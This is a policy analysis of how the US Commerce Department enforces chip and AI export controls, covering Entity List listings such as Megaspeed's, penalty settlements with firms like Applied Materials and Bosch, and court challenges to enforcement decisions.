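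The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. No law requires developers to wait for approval, and OpenAI could have refused. But Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight will probably treat a request almost as an order.

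Many critics of the letter support letting the government block dangerous models. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power, with a fair and transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Under a formal licensing law, developers could know the criteria and deadlines in advance and appeal a refusal. The unofficial system is more flexible, which matters when the technology changes every few months, but it makes favoritism hard to detect.

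Others object to the restrictions themselves. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but by the end of June he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). RANE, a risk analysis firm, says delays could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

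## Putting a company on the Entity List before a violation is proved

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. When officials want suppliers everywhere to stop selling to a foreign company, they can put it on the Entity List. Suppliers then often need a license to supply the company with anything subject to the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they can use almost none of the license exceptions that let exporters skip an application. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* quotes BIS's warning that transactions "of any nature" with a listed party carry a red flag, so cautious companies may also stop trade that needs no license.

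### How the committee decides

Any department on the End-User Review Committee can propose adding a company to the Entity List. The 30-day voting period starts when Commerce, as chair, circulates the proposal, but the procedure published by the Bureau of Industry and Security sets no deadline for doing so. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President. The company has no part in this process. The committee can also send a private is-informed letter instead of publishing a listing.

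To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). The company's conduct doesn't have to be illegal. Officials need specific facts rather than a hunch, but they don't have to prove that the risk exists or that the company will act against US interests.

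Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a company works with smugglers and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will divert chips in the next year. The probability of diversion is then 20%, which a committee could plausibly call a significant risk. But in the earlier cost example, an open-ended restriction that would close an innocent firm required a probability of 50%.

ECRA lets BIS publish a listing as a final rule without prior notice or public comment, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) explains. Advance notice would let a company stockpile goods first, but that reason for secrecy no longer applies once the listing takes effect. The company still gets no hearing at that point, though it has a right to ask for removal.

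### Getting off the list

A listed company can write to the committee's chair, in English, and explain why its entry should be removed or changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made this right explicit in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The same 30-day voting period applies once the chair circulates the request. A department that disagrees with the result can escalate the matter, but the company can't do so or use BIS's ordinary appeals process.

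Removing a company from the list requires a unanimous vote, which makes mistaken listings hard to correct. Suppose five departments consider a request from a company that poses no risk, and each has an 80% chance of recognizing this. If they judged independently, at least three would vote for removal about 94% of the time, but all five would do so only about 33% of the time. In practice, departments share evidence and persuade one another, so the gap between these two figures is probably smaller.

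Requiring a unanimous vote to remove a company has some merit, because one department may have intelligence that the others lack, and a mistaken removal lets a smuggler buy again. But it also means that a company can stay on the list on evidence that would not be enough to put it there, since adding a company takes at least three of the five votes and a single vote can block its removal. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, which should catch some entries that no longer meet the standard.

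Some requests for removal succeed. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) removed five parties in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates after they asked, and Visual Compliance's *removal of certain persons from the entity list* quotes a 2017 rule that removed seven more. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed one Chinese entity after reviewing "additional information." Without a count of the requests the committee refused, nobody outside the government can calculate a success rate or tell how long an innocent company should expect to wait.

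### Megaspeed

The committee doesn't need proof of a violation, but it can take a long time to act. The 2024 and 2025 dates below come from a joint statement by Commerce and Justice, which The Legal 500 summarizes.

| When | What happened | Time before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed after spotting suspicious activity | 23 to 35 months |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | About 18 months |
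| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore officers inspect its site and interview its chief executive | About 17 months |
| Early November 2026 | Press reports about Megaspeed and Nvidia make the case politically urgent | About 2 weeks |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce lists Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand | |

After the inspection, officials took about 17 times as long as the committee's 30-day voting period. After the press reports, they took two weeks.

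In the listing rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but did not state that anyone had diverted any.

The months before the inspection may have mattered more than the months after it, which critics concentrate on. Megaspeed first imported Nvidia chips in June 2024, according to customs records reported by Hindustan Times. By November 2025, the company and its affiliates had imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Much of it probably arrived in the 12 months before Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Commerce's inquiry was open for at least the last five of those months. If the chips were going to forbidden users, holding shipments in early 2025 would have stopped more of them than a listing that autumn.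 But officials had less evidence then, and Megaspeed may simply have been renting out computing power in a way that much of the industry thought was legal.

### Failure or continuing investigation?

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pushed for action against Megaspeed, said Commerce still had to explain to Congress why the listing took so long. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen." Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk.

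Bessent's explanation is incomplete. If Treasury was taking part, it could have joined State and Defense to outvote Commerce on the five-member committee. If it wasn't, State and Defense were only two of four members, but they could still have escalated the matter beyond Commerce. Commerce's "pen" would be decisive mainly if Commerce never circulated a proposal, and it is unclear whether any department formally made one.

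Commerce and Justice described a continuing criminal investigation and promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred." Their statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not mention the Entity List, so it did not explain the delay.

The criminal case was a weak reason to postpone listing Megaspeed. Postponement can be justified when publicity may prompt suspects to destroy evidence or leave the country, but agents had already visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, and Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list. Diplomacy may better explain the delay. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and was holding back the listing of more than 100 companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

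Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On November 12 it announced it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its chips. A complete inventory would be strong evidence for or against the company's claim if investigators could match the serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records and inspect the chips.

Hearing from the companies could also have cleared up simpler disputes. MSFusion, one of the listed Malaysian companies, had said a week earlier that it had no equity links to Megaspeed, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. But The Straits Times describes it as a Megaspeed subsidiary. Officials could have asked MSFusion for its shareholder register, although a company can have close ties to a smuggler without sharing an owner.

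### Apex

Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the seven companies, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. Even if that is true, the listing could still be justified, because BIS only had to find a significant risk that Apex would divert them. A clean record is evidence of low risk, but a company can't prove what it will do in the future.

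The published rule gave no specific findings about Apex. Corporate records show that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and prepaid up to nearly $474 million that June, when Megaspeed's chip imports began. A person close to Alibaba told reporters that the money was essentially a deposit on rented computing power, of the kind companies like Megaspeed normally want before they buy chips. By this account, Apex was a large customer in a kind of deal that the US government had allowed for years.

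The collateral for the payment gives more reason for suspicion. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, had pledged computer equipment to Apex. If the equipment included restricted chips and Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, Apex, a company with a Chinese parent, might have gained a claim to them. That would be a diversion risk, but BIS has not said that this was its concern, and companies commonly pledge equipment as security for large debts.

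Alibaba said it would "seek all legal avenues." As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have sued over Apex, although it was already challenging a separate Pentagon list in court. Commerce does not appear to have changed any of the seven entries either.

### How much the listing restricts

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the listing had "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out the provision that would have stopped Megaspeed from buying AI chips. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reproduced his post.

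His objection concerns goods made outside the United States, which matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. A listing restricts only items subject to the EAR. These include American goods, but they include foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when a "foreign direct product rule" covers them because their makers used American technology. BIS can extend a listing to a wider range of foreign-made goods by adding a note called "footnote 4" to the company's entry. It did so for 16 entities in a January 2025 rule in the Federal Register, but it did not do so for Megaspeed.

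McGuire's conclusion goes too far. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that another foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Those chips are therefore subject to the EAR, and Megaspeed's entry applies to them. The table compares three items a supplier might send to Megaspeed in Singapore.

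| Item | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Nvidia chip made in Taiwan | License required under the November 19 rule | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Less powerful chip made in Taiwan | Usually no license | Usually no license, because there is no footnote 4 |
| Ordinary spare part made in the United States | Usually no license | License required, with a presumption of denial |

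The listing therefore made a probable obstacle to getting advanced chips nearly certain, four days after the new license requirement for Singapore took effect. It may hurt Megaspeed more by cutting off American parts and software and frightening away business partners. It does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it already has. McGuire suggested that BIS may have left out footnote 4 either by mistake or to limit the restrictions. If it was a mistake, more consultation before publication might have caught it.

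### When a supplier acts first

Nvidia's "no sell" decision probably limited Megaspeed's supply of chips more than the listing did, and it came 17 months earlier. Nvidia made the decision within about two months of the government's request for sales records, and did not need a committee vote or a Federal Register notice to do so.

Suppliers can act this quickly because they owe customers few procedural protections. A listed company gets a published entry and a right to request removal, but a customer dropped by its supplier may get no reasons and have nobody to appeal to, unless its contract provides otherwise. The joint statement gives no reason for Nvidia's decision. If the records request prompted it, officials got much of the effect of an order without having to justify one. The law firm Diaz Trade Law, writing in The Legal 500, advises companies that depend on a single source of chips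 to treat a supplier's compliance hold as a business threat as well as a legal problem.

A private cut-off also binds only one supplier. Server makers and resellers may not know about it, so the customer can try to buy the same chips from them. A listing in the summer of 2025 would have warned all of them.

When officials decide whether to list a company, they should consider whether it is already cut off. If it is, listing it prevents less additional harm, but also does less additional harm to the company if it is innocent. If both harms fall by half, the threshold probability stays the same.

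### Automatic coverage of affiliates

BIS had to name Megaspeed's affiliates one by one. Under the traditional approach, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains. A listed company could therefore keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary until officials found it.

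The affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically extended a listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that listed parties' stakes are added together, so one with 30% and another with 20% are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third even though the listed company's indirect share is only 25%.

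The rule considers only ownership, so a listed company can own 49% of an affiliate and appoint its whole board without triggering it. An owner with 50% could escape the rule by selling a 1% stake. Exporters also can't rely on checking names against a list. If they know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much, they must find out or apply for a license.

With the rule in force, BIS could have covered any current or future majority-owned subsidiaries of Megaspeed just by listing Megaspeed. But BIS would still have had to name Apex, whose parent Alibaba was not on the Entity List. It would also have had to name MSFusion if that company was telling the truth about its ownership. Coverage passes only from owners to the companies they own, so listing Apex does not restrict Alibaba.

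Automatic coverage is much faster than separate findings, but it lets officials restrict an affiliate without any evidence about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that listed companies own 1,000 affiliates and use 100 of them to evade controls. The rule restricts all 1,000, including the 900 innocent ones. By the earlier formula, this is worthwhile only if missing an evader does at least nine times as much harm as restricting an innocent affiliate. Case-by-case listing would spare most of the 900, but each decision might take the committee weeks or months, and an owner can usually register a new company much faster.

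Under the rule, innocent affiliates can ask the committee to exclude them from their owner's entry, but the committee must agree unanimously, and they remain restricted while they wait. It might be better to cover affiliates at once but give officials a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to justify keeping any that ask to be excluded. That would preserve most of the rule's speed, although many requests at once could overwhelm the committee.

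The rule was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it from November 10, 2025, in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, to match an extension of the trade truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before extending the suspension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has not revised the rule, which will return after January 10 unless the bureau acts again. Until then, officials still have to find and name each affiliate.

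## Charging and penalizing a violation

A company on the Entity List or under a temporary denial order can respond only after the restriction takes effect, if at all. Before imposing a civil penalty, BIS must state its charges and, if the company contests them, prove them. This gives the company far more protection, but the process usually takes years, and few companies go through all of it.

### From investigation to final decision

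BIS often begins with a proposed charging letter, which lets the company respond and negotiate before a formal case exists. If they can't agree, BIS serves the real charging letter and the case goes to an administrative law judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security rules set these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company answers and asks for a hearing | 30 days |
| Both sides respond to the judge's recommended decision | 12 days, then 8 days for replies |
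| The Under Secretary makes the final decision | 30 days after receiving the recommendation |
| The whole case | One year from the company's answer, unless the judge extends it |

The company can demand documents, call witnesses and ask the judge for subpoenas. If BIS relies on secret evidence, the judge can order an unclassified summary and compare it with the original, or arrange for the company's lawyer to see the evidence. The head of BIS still makes the final decision, as in appeals against temporary denial orders, so the company must go to federal court for a ruling from outside the agency.

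### What BIS has to prove

In a contested case, BIS must show that a violation more likely than not occurred. For a basic charge of exporting without a license, BIS doesn't have to show that the company knew it was breaking the law. A federal appeals court upheld this strict liability standard in 1993, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*.

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, paid a large penalty under this rule. In September 2020, BIS sent it an is-informed letter requiring a license before it sold certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied then began sending partly built ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to South Korea with the parts to finish them. Workers there completed and tested the machines and shipped them to China. Applied's trade staff reasoned that this work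 "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods that needed no license.

That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. In BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, officials accepted that the company misunderstood the rules but still charged it with 54 illegal shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts. Some of the evidence looks worse than a simple mistake. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. But Applied was also applying for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts, and it feared that SMIC would switch to a competitor while BIS considered the applications.

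The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $364,992 in 2024 and rises with inflation. Applied paid the maximum of twice the transaction value, about $252 million.

A criminal conviction, by contrast, requires a willful violation, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Applied Materials (2026) said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. A company can therefore owe the largest civil penalty the law allows for conduct that prosecutors choose not to charge.

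### How long the cases take

The table compares four settlements. The Cadence percentage uses the value of its 56 main sales and loans.

| Company | Charged conduct | Settlement announced | Time since last violation | BIS penalty | Share of goods' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | September 2015 to December 2021 | July 2025 | 3 years 7 months | $95 million | About 210% |
| Exyte | March 2021 to March 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years 9 months | $1.5 million | 53% |
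| Applied Materials | November 2020 to July 2022 | February 2026 | 3 years 7 months | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch | September 2020 to September 2024 | June 2026 | 1 year 9 months | $36.2 million | 50% |

The wait from the first violation ranged from almost five years to almost ten, though BIS may not have known about the conduct for all of that time. In the case that took almost ten years, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold chip-design tools to a customer that was really the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, an employee warned colleagues in May 2015 to be careful which name they used because the subject was "too sensitive." The company's American lawyers discovered the connection only in September 2020, when a rule change led them to check customers more closely. That was about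 halfway between the first violation and the settlement.

Federal officials generally have five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, which should push them to act. But BIS can ask a company to extend the deadline, and it may reduce the penalty if the company agrees. In three of the four cases, the earliest charged conduct was more than five years old by the time of the settlement. An extension gives both sides time to establish the facts, and without one BIS might have to file charges on weaker evidence, but it also removes the main outside pressure to finish the case.

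More staff could shorten the wait. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and requested another $215 million for the following year, which would be enough to more than double its enforcement team.

### What voluntary disclosure is worth

Exyte and Bosch both reported their own violations. The Shanghai subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for Chinese distributors to supply flowmeters and other parts to an SMIC factory without realizing that US rules covered deliveries within China. Two Bosch subsidiaries sold sensors and software to Huawei without recognizing that a foreign direct product rule applied.

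BIS starts its settlement calculations from these ceilings and then adjusts for factors such as cooperation:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Half the transaction value | Half the legal maximum |
| Company did not disclose it | The full transaction value | The legal maximum |

Bosch's penalty was half the value of its exports. Without disclosure, the starting penalty could have been as high as $72.4 million, or about $145 million if BIS had considered the case egregious. Disclosure probably saved Bosch at least $36 million, assuming BIS would otherwise have found the violations and charged the full value. Disclosure also helped Bosch avoid prosecution, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

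Mondaq (2026) compares Exyte's $1.5 million penalty with a legal maximum of over $5 million. This exaggerates the benefit of disclosure, because the ceiling for an ordinary undisclosed case would have been about $2.85 million. Disclosure did not obviously save time. Exyte waited slightly longer after its last violation than Cadence or Applied did, while Bosch waited less than half as long.

Disclosing an ordinary violation halves the fine, so it lowers a company's expected fine if the chance of being caught is above 50%. BIS also treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. If hiding it turned an ordinary case into an egregious one, the fine could be four times as high as with disclosure, and disclosing would lower the expected fine at any chance of being caught above 25%. The risk of prosecution gives companies a further reason to disclose.

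### Why companies settle

None of the administrative cases that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025 was a contested penalty case.

A company that refuses to settle takes several risks. BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction when it settles early, but it can add the others if the case goes to a judge. It also warns that penalties will usually be higher once litigation begins. A formal charging letter is public from the start, while a company that settles first can announce the accusation and its resolution on the same day. A company that depends on export licenses also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that issues them.

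Officials also benefit from settling, because they save staff time and avoid revealing sources or defending a doubtful legal theory. But no independent judge tests the case. Exyte gave up its rights to a hearing and court review, and the rules do not allow anyone to appeal or reopen a settlement. A company that loses at a hearing, by contrast, can ask to reopen the case within a year if important new evidence appears.

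The Applied settlement also left a legal question open. BIS maintained that machines begun in the United States stay American if later work abroad adds "little or no" foreign content. It did not say how much would change their status. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says the case raises significant questions for other companies that assemble goods abroad from American parts. A ruling in a contested case might have given those companies a clearer rule, but it would have taken longer.

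### Whether a late penalty deters

By the time Applied settled, all 54 machines had been gone for more than three and a half years, so the penalty was useful mainly for discouraging other violations.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that speed may matter less than the chance of being caught. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more reliably than the severity of punishment. The evidence on speed is mixed. In a Hawaii trial, probationers who faced a prompt, short jail stay for each violation had fewer new arrests, but a later trial in four other states did not reproduce that result. These studies concern individuals, and a company with lawyers and a compliance budget may respond differently.

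Bosch's figures show why the chance of being caught matters. Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* puts the profit on Bosch's exports at more than $11.4 million. Bosch does not appear to have broken the rules on purpose. For a company that did so to earn the same profit, a $36.2 million fine would make the violation unprofitable only if the chance of paying it were above about 32%. At the legal maximum of about $145 million, a chance of 8% would be enough.

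Delay also makes a fine cheaper. At an interest rate of 8%, a $252 million fine due in five years costs a company about $172 million today. Officials could normally offset this with a larger fine, but Applied's was already at the maximum. That maximum depends on the value of the illegal shipments, which may be much smaller than the business at stake. BIS found that losing all of SMIC's business would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year, about four times the penalty.

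The threat of losing a job can also deter violations. BIS (2026) announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at Applied. A manager may fear that more than a fine that shareholders pay, but neither threat does much to stop a company that sincerely believes it is obeying the law. Such a company needs to learn quickly that its reading is wrong. Other companies that shared Applied's reasoning could have kept shipping for years before BIS publicly rejected that reasoning. Officials could publish guidance on a disputed rule while still investigating, without naming the company.

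### ZTE and the suspended ban

BIS can strengthen a late settlement by adding a ban that it suspends as long as the company keeps its promises. The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, shows how quickly such a ban can take effect.

In March 2016, BIS put ZTE on the Entity List over illegal sales to Iran, but soon gave it temporary permission to keep buying American goods. A year later, ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to combined civil and criminal penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year ban on dealing in American goods, which BIS suspended.

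ZTE had told officials that it was disciplining the employees involved, but it had paid many of them full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, because it could not make its products without American parts. President Trump then said he was working with China's president to get the company back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its leadership and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days, and imposed a new suspended ban of ten years.

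Officials can activate a suspended ban quickly because they do not have to prove the original violation again. But the procedure that led to the ban did not cover the new accusation. The rules require BIS to notify the company before activating the ban, though they let the deciding official choose how much opportunity the company gets to respond. That may be enough for a missed payment, which is easy to check. A disputed claim that the company lied or diverted more goods needs a fuller hearing, even if BIS restricts some of the company's trade in the meantime.

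The ZTE ban was also too severe for the government to keep in place for long. A major company threatened with a ban that could destroy it may obey, but it may also expect politicians to rescue it. BIS can limit a ban to particular goods or customers, and a narrower ban on ZTE would have been easier to sustain.

Applied's settlement includes a suspended three-year ban with much narrower conditions. BIS can activate it if the company fails to pay on time or to complete two audits. Those conditions are easy to verify, but a new illegal shipment alone would not trigger the ban.

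### Whether the penalty hearings are constitutional

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right bars the SEC from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings. BIS also holds penalty hearings without a jury, and lawyers at Miller & Chevalier have warned that the ruling could limit BIS's powers.

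The Court upheld a different system in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission can announce a fine without a jury because the company doesn't have to pay until the government wins a completely new trial, where the company can have a jury. Until then, the company owes no interest and the commission can't hold the unpaid fine against it.

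This ruling may not help BIS much. BIS's rules treat a penalty decision as final, subject to court review or collection, and do not guarantee a new jury trial. In the Applied and Exyte settlements, BIS charges interest on late payments and makes export licenses conditional on payment. If it did the same after a contested hearing, its penalties would be more binding than the ones the Court upheld.

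BIS has a better argument under the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide some kinds of cases without a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* lists foreign commerce among the traditional examples of public rights. Exporting without a license also has no close equivalent in the old common law, unlike the securities fraud in *Jarkesy*. But the Court warned in *Jarkesy* against reading the exception too broadly, and a BIS charge of making false statements looks more like fraud.

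If BIS lost a challenge to its hearings based on *Jarkesy*, the ruling would threaten its fines more than its trade restrictions, because the Court in that case gave most weight to the fact that the SEC was seeking money as punishment. BIS might then rely more on temporary orders and listings, which give companies fewer protections than the hearings did. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an accused company choose between BIS's judge and a jury trial in federal court, as some members proposed for other agencies after *Jarkesy*.

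## Challenging an enforcement decision in court

A company that BIS has listed or cut off can sue in federal court, but judges can review BIS's decisions on far fewer grounds than they can for most agencies. Courts apply the ordinary rules to the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, so the Pentagon's record in court gives some idea of the scrutiny BIS avoids.

### What a court normally asks

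Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how US agencies act, a judge can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." The agency must give reasons that match the evidence it had at the time (the record), and that evidence must lead rationally to the decision. Judges don't ask whether they would have decided the same way, but the agency's lawyers can't defend a decision with reasons they think of later.

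On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, partly because a Chinese state aviation company supposedly owned 5.32% of it. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that officials had misread two web posts. A fund linked to the aviation company had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares, which by WuXi's calculation bought about 0.001% of the company.

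The Pentagon's other reasons concerned drug studies at hospitals linked to the Chinese military or to universities under a defense agency, but the records named WuXi only as an outside laboratory. Boasberg pointed out that the University of Michigan had a more direct role in one such study, so by the same logic it would be a Chinese military company too.

The judge blocked WuXi AppTec's listing on August 7, after 60 days. WuXi's customers were already leaving, and the company could not recover its losses because the government has legal immunity. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon removed the company in November but kept the option of relisting it on other grounds. The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* cautions that such a ruling means only that the agency failed to connect its evidence to its conclusion,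 not that the connection is impossible to make.

WuXi met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 and answered their questions, but it didn't see the report behind the listing until after it sued. Its finance staff could probably have spotted the ownership mistake in minutes.

Two companies had won similar injunctions in 2021 against an earlier version of the list, which barred Americans from investing in them. The Pentagon had listed the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung on January 14. Its evidence against Xiaomi included a state award to the company's founder and the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. A judge thought this far too weak to show a link to the Chinese military and blocked the Xiaomi listing on March 12. He blocked Luokung's on May 5. Xiaomi's removal became final that month, and neither company was on the new investment blacklist that President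 Biden issued in June.

### How ECRA removes this review

The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts almost everything BIS does under ECRA from the APA's main requirements, including those on judicial review. One of the two exceptions covers civil penalties, so a company facing a fine can demand a formal hearing. A company on the Entity List can argue only that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it (an "ultra vires" claim) or that BIS violated the Constitution.

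Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, challenged its Entity List designation in court. The Commerce Department had listed it in July 2020 for allegedly using the forced labor of Muslim minorities, which the company denied. Esquel argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows listings over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights.

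The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument two years later. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, listed three things that a company must show:

- any bar on judicial review in the statute is implied, not express
- the company has no other way to get its claim reviewed
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute

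Esquel failed on the last of these. The part of ECRA that creates the list refers to weapons and terrorism, but another part lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, and protecting human rights is one of the law's stated aims. In an ordinary case, the judges might have asked which reading was better, but here Esquel lost because nothing in the statute clearly prohibited the listing. Katsas also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy.

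He compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. Eleven days earlier, the same court had rejected such a claim from FedEx, which objected to Commerce penalizing carriers for violations they did not know about. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

Esquel also argued that Commerce never gave the "specific and articulable facts" its own rules require for a listing. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could support an ultra vires claim. He added that judges could not check the facts or the explanation without bringing back the review that Congress had removed. The evidence standard for the Entity List is therefore almost impossible to enforce in court. WuXi would probably have lost if BIS, rather than the Pentagon, had made the 5.32% mistake.

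Esquel's talks with the government also failed. Just Style reports that the company blamed officials' inability to give "any concrete timeline" for removing it.

A challenge to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would face the same obstacle. Lawyers disagree about whether access to a model is an export, so it would be hard to show that ECRA clearly forbids Commerce's reading. The complaint that Commerce skipped the interagency process for emerging technologies looks more promising, because ECRA specifically requires that process. But a company would still have to show that the requirement applied to the letter.

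### What due process still requires

Courts can still hear constitutional claims when a statute seems to rule out any lawsuit. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The statute's text barred courts from reviewing the president's decision.

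In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington heard the case because the statute did not clearly bar a complaint about the procedure. The court held that the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not question the president's view that Ralls's purchase was dangerous. The two sides settled in 2015.

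Ralls could claim due process because it was an American company with property in Oregon. In a 1999 case about an Iranian opposition group, the same court held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. That rule excludes many companies on the Entity List. A Singapore company that had paid for servers still in a California warehouse would probably have a better claim than one whose servers were all in Asia.

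The company must also have lost something the Constitution protects. A damaged reputation is not enough unless the company shows that it also lost a legal right or that the damage has largely shut it out of its line of business. In August 2026, Judge Bradley Garcia wrote two opinions, four days apart, that depended on this distinction. Both concerned Chinese companies that the Pentagon had listed without advance notice.

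The drone maker DJI argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) rejected the claim because DJI sold drones worldwide and was still the market leader. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, argued that listed companies lose the right to compete for certain federal contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) agreed that this was enough. DJI was also shut out of defense contracts, but its lawyers did not make that argument on appeal.

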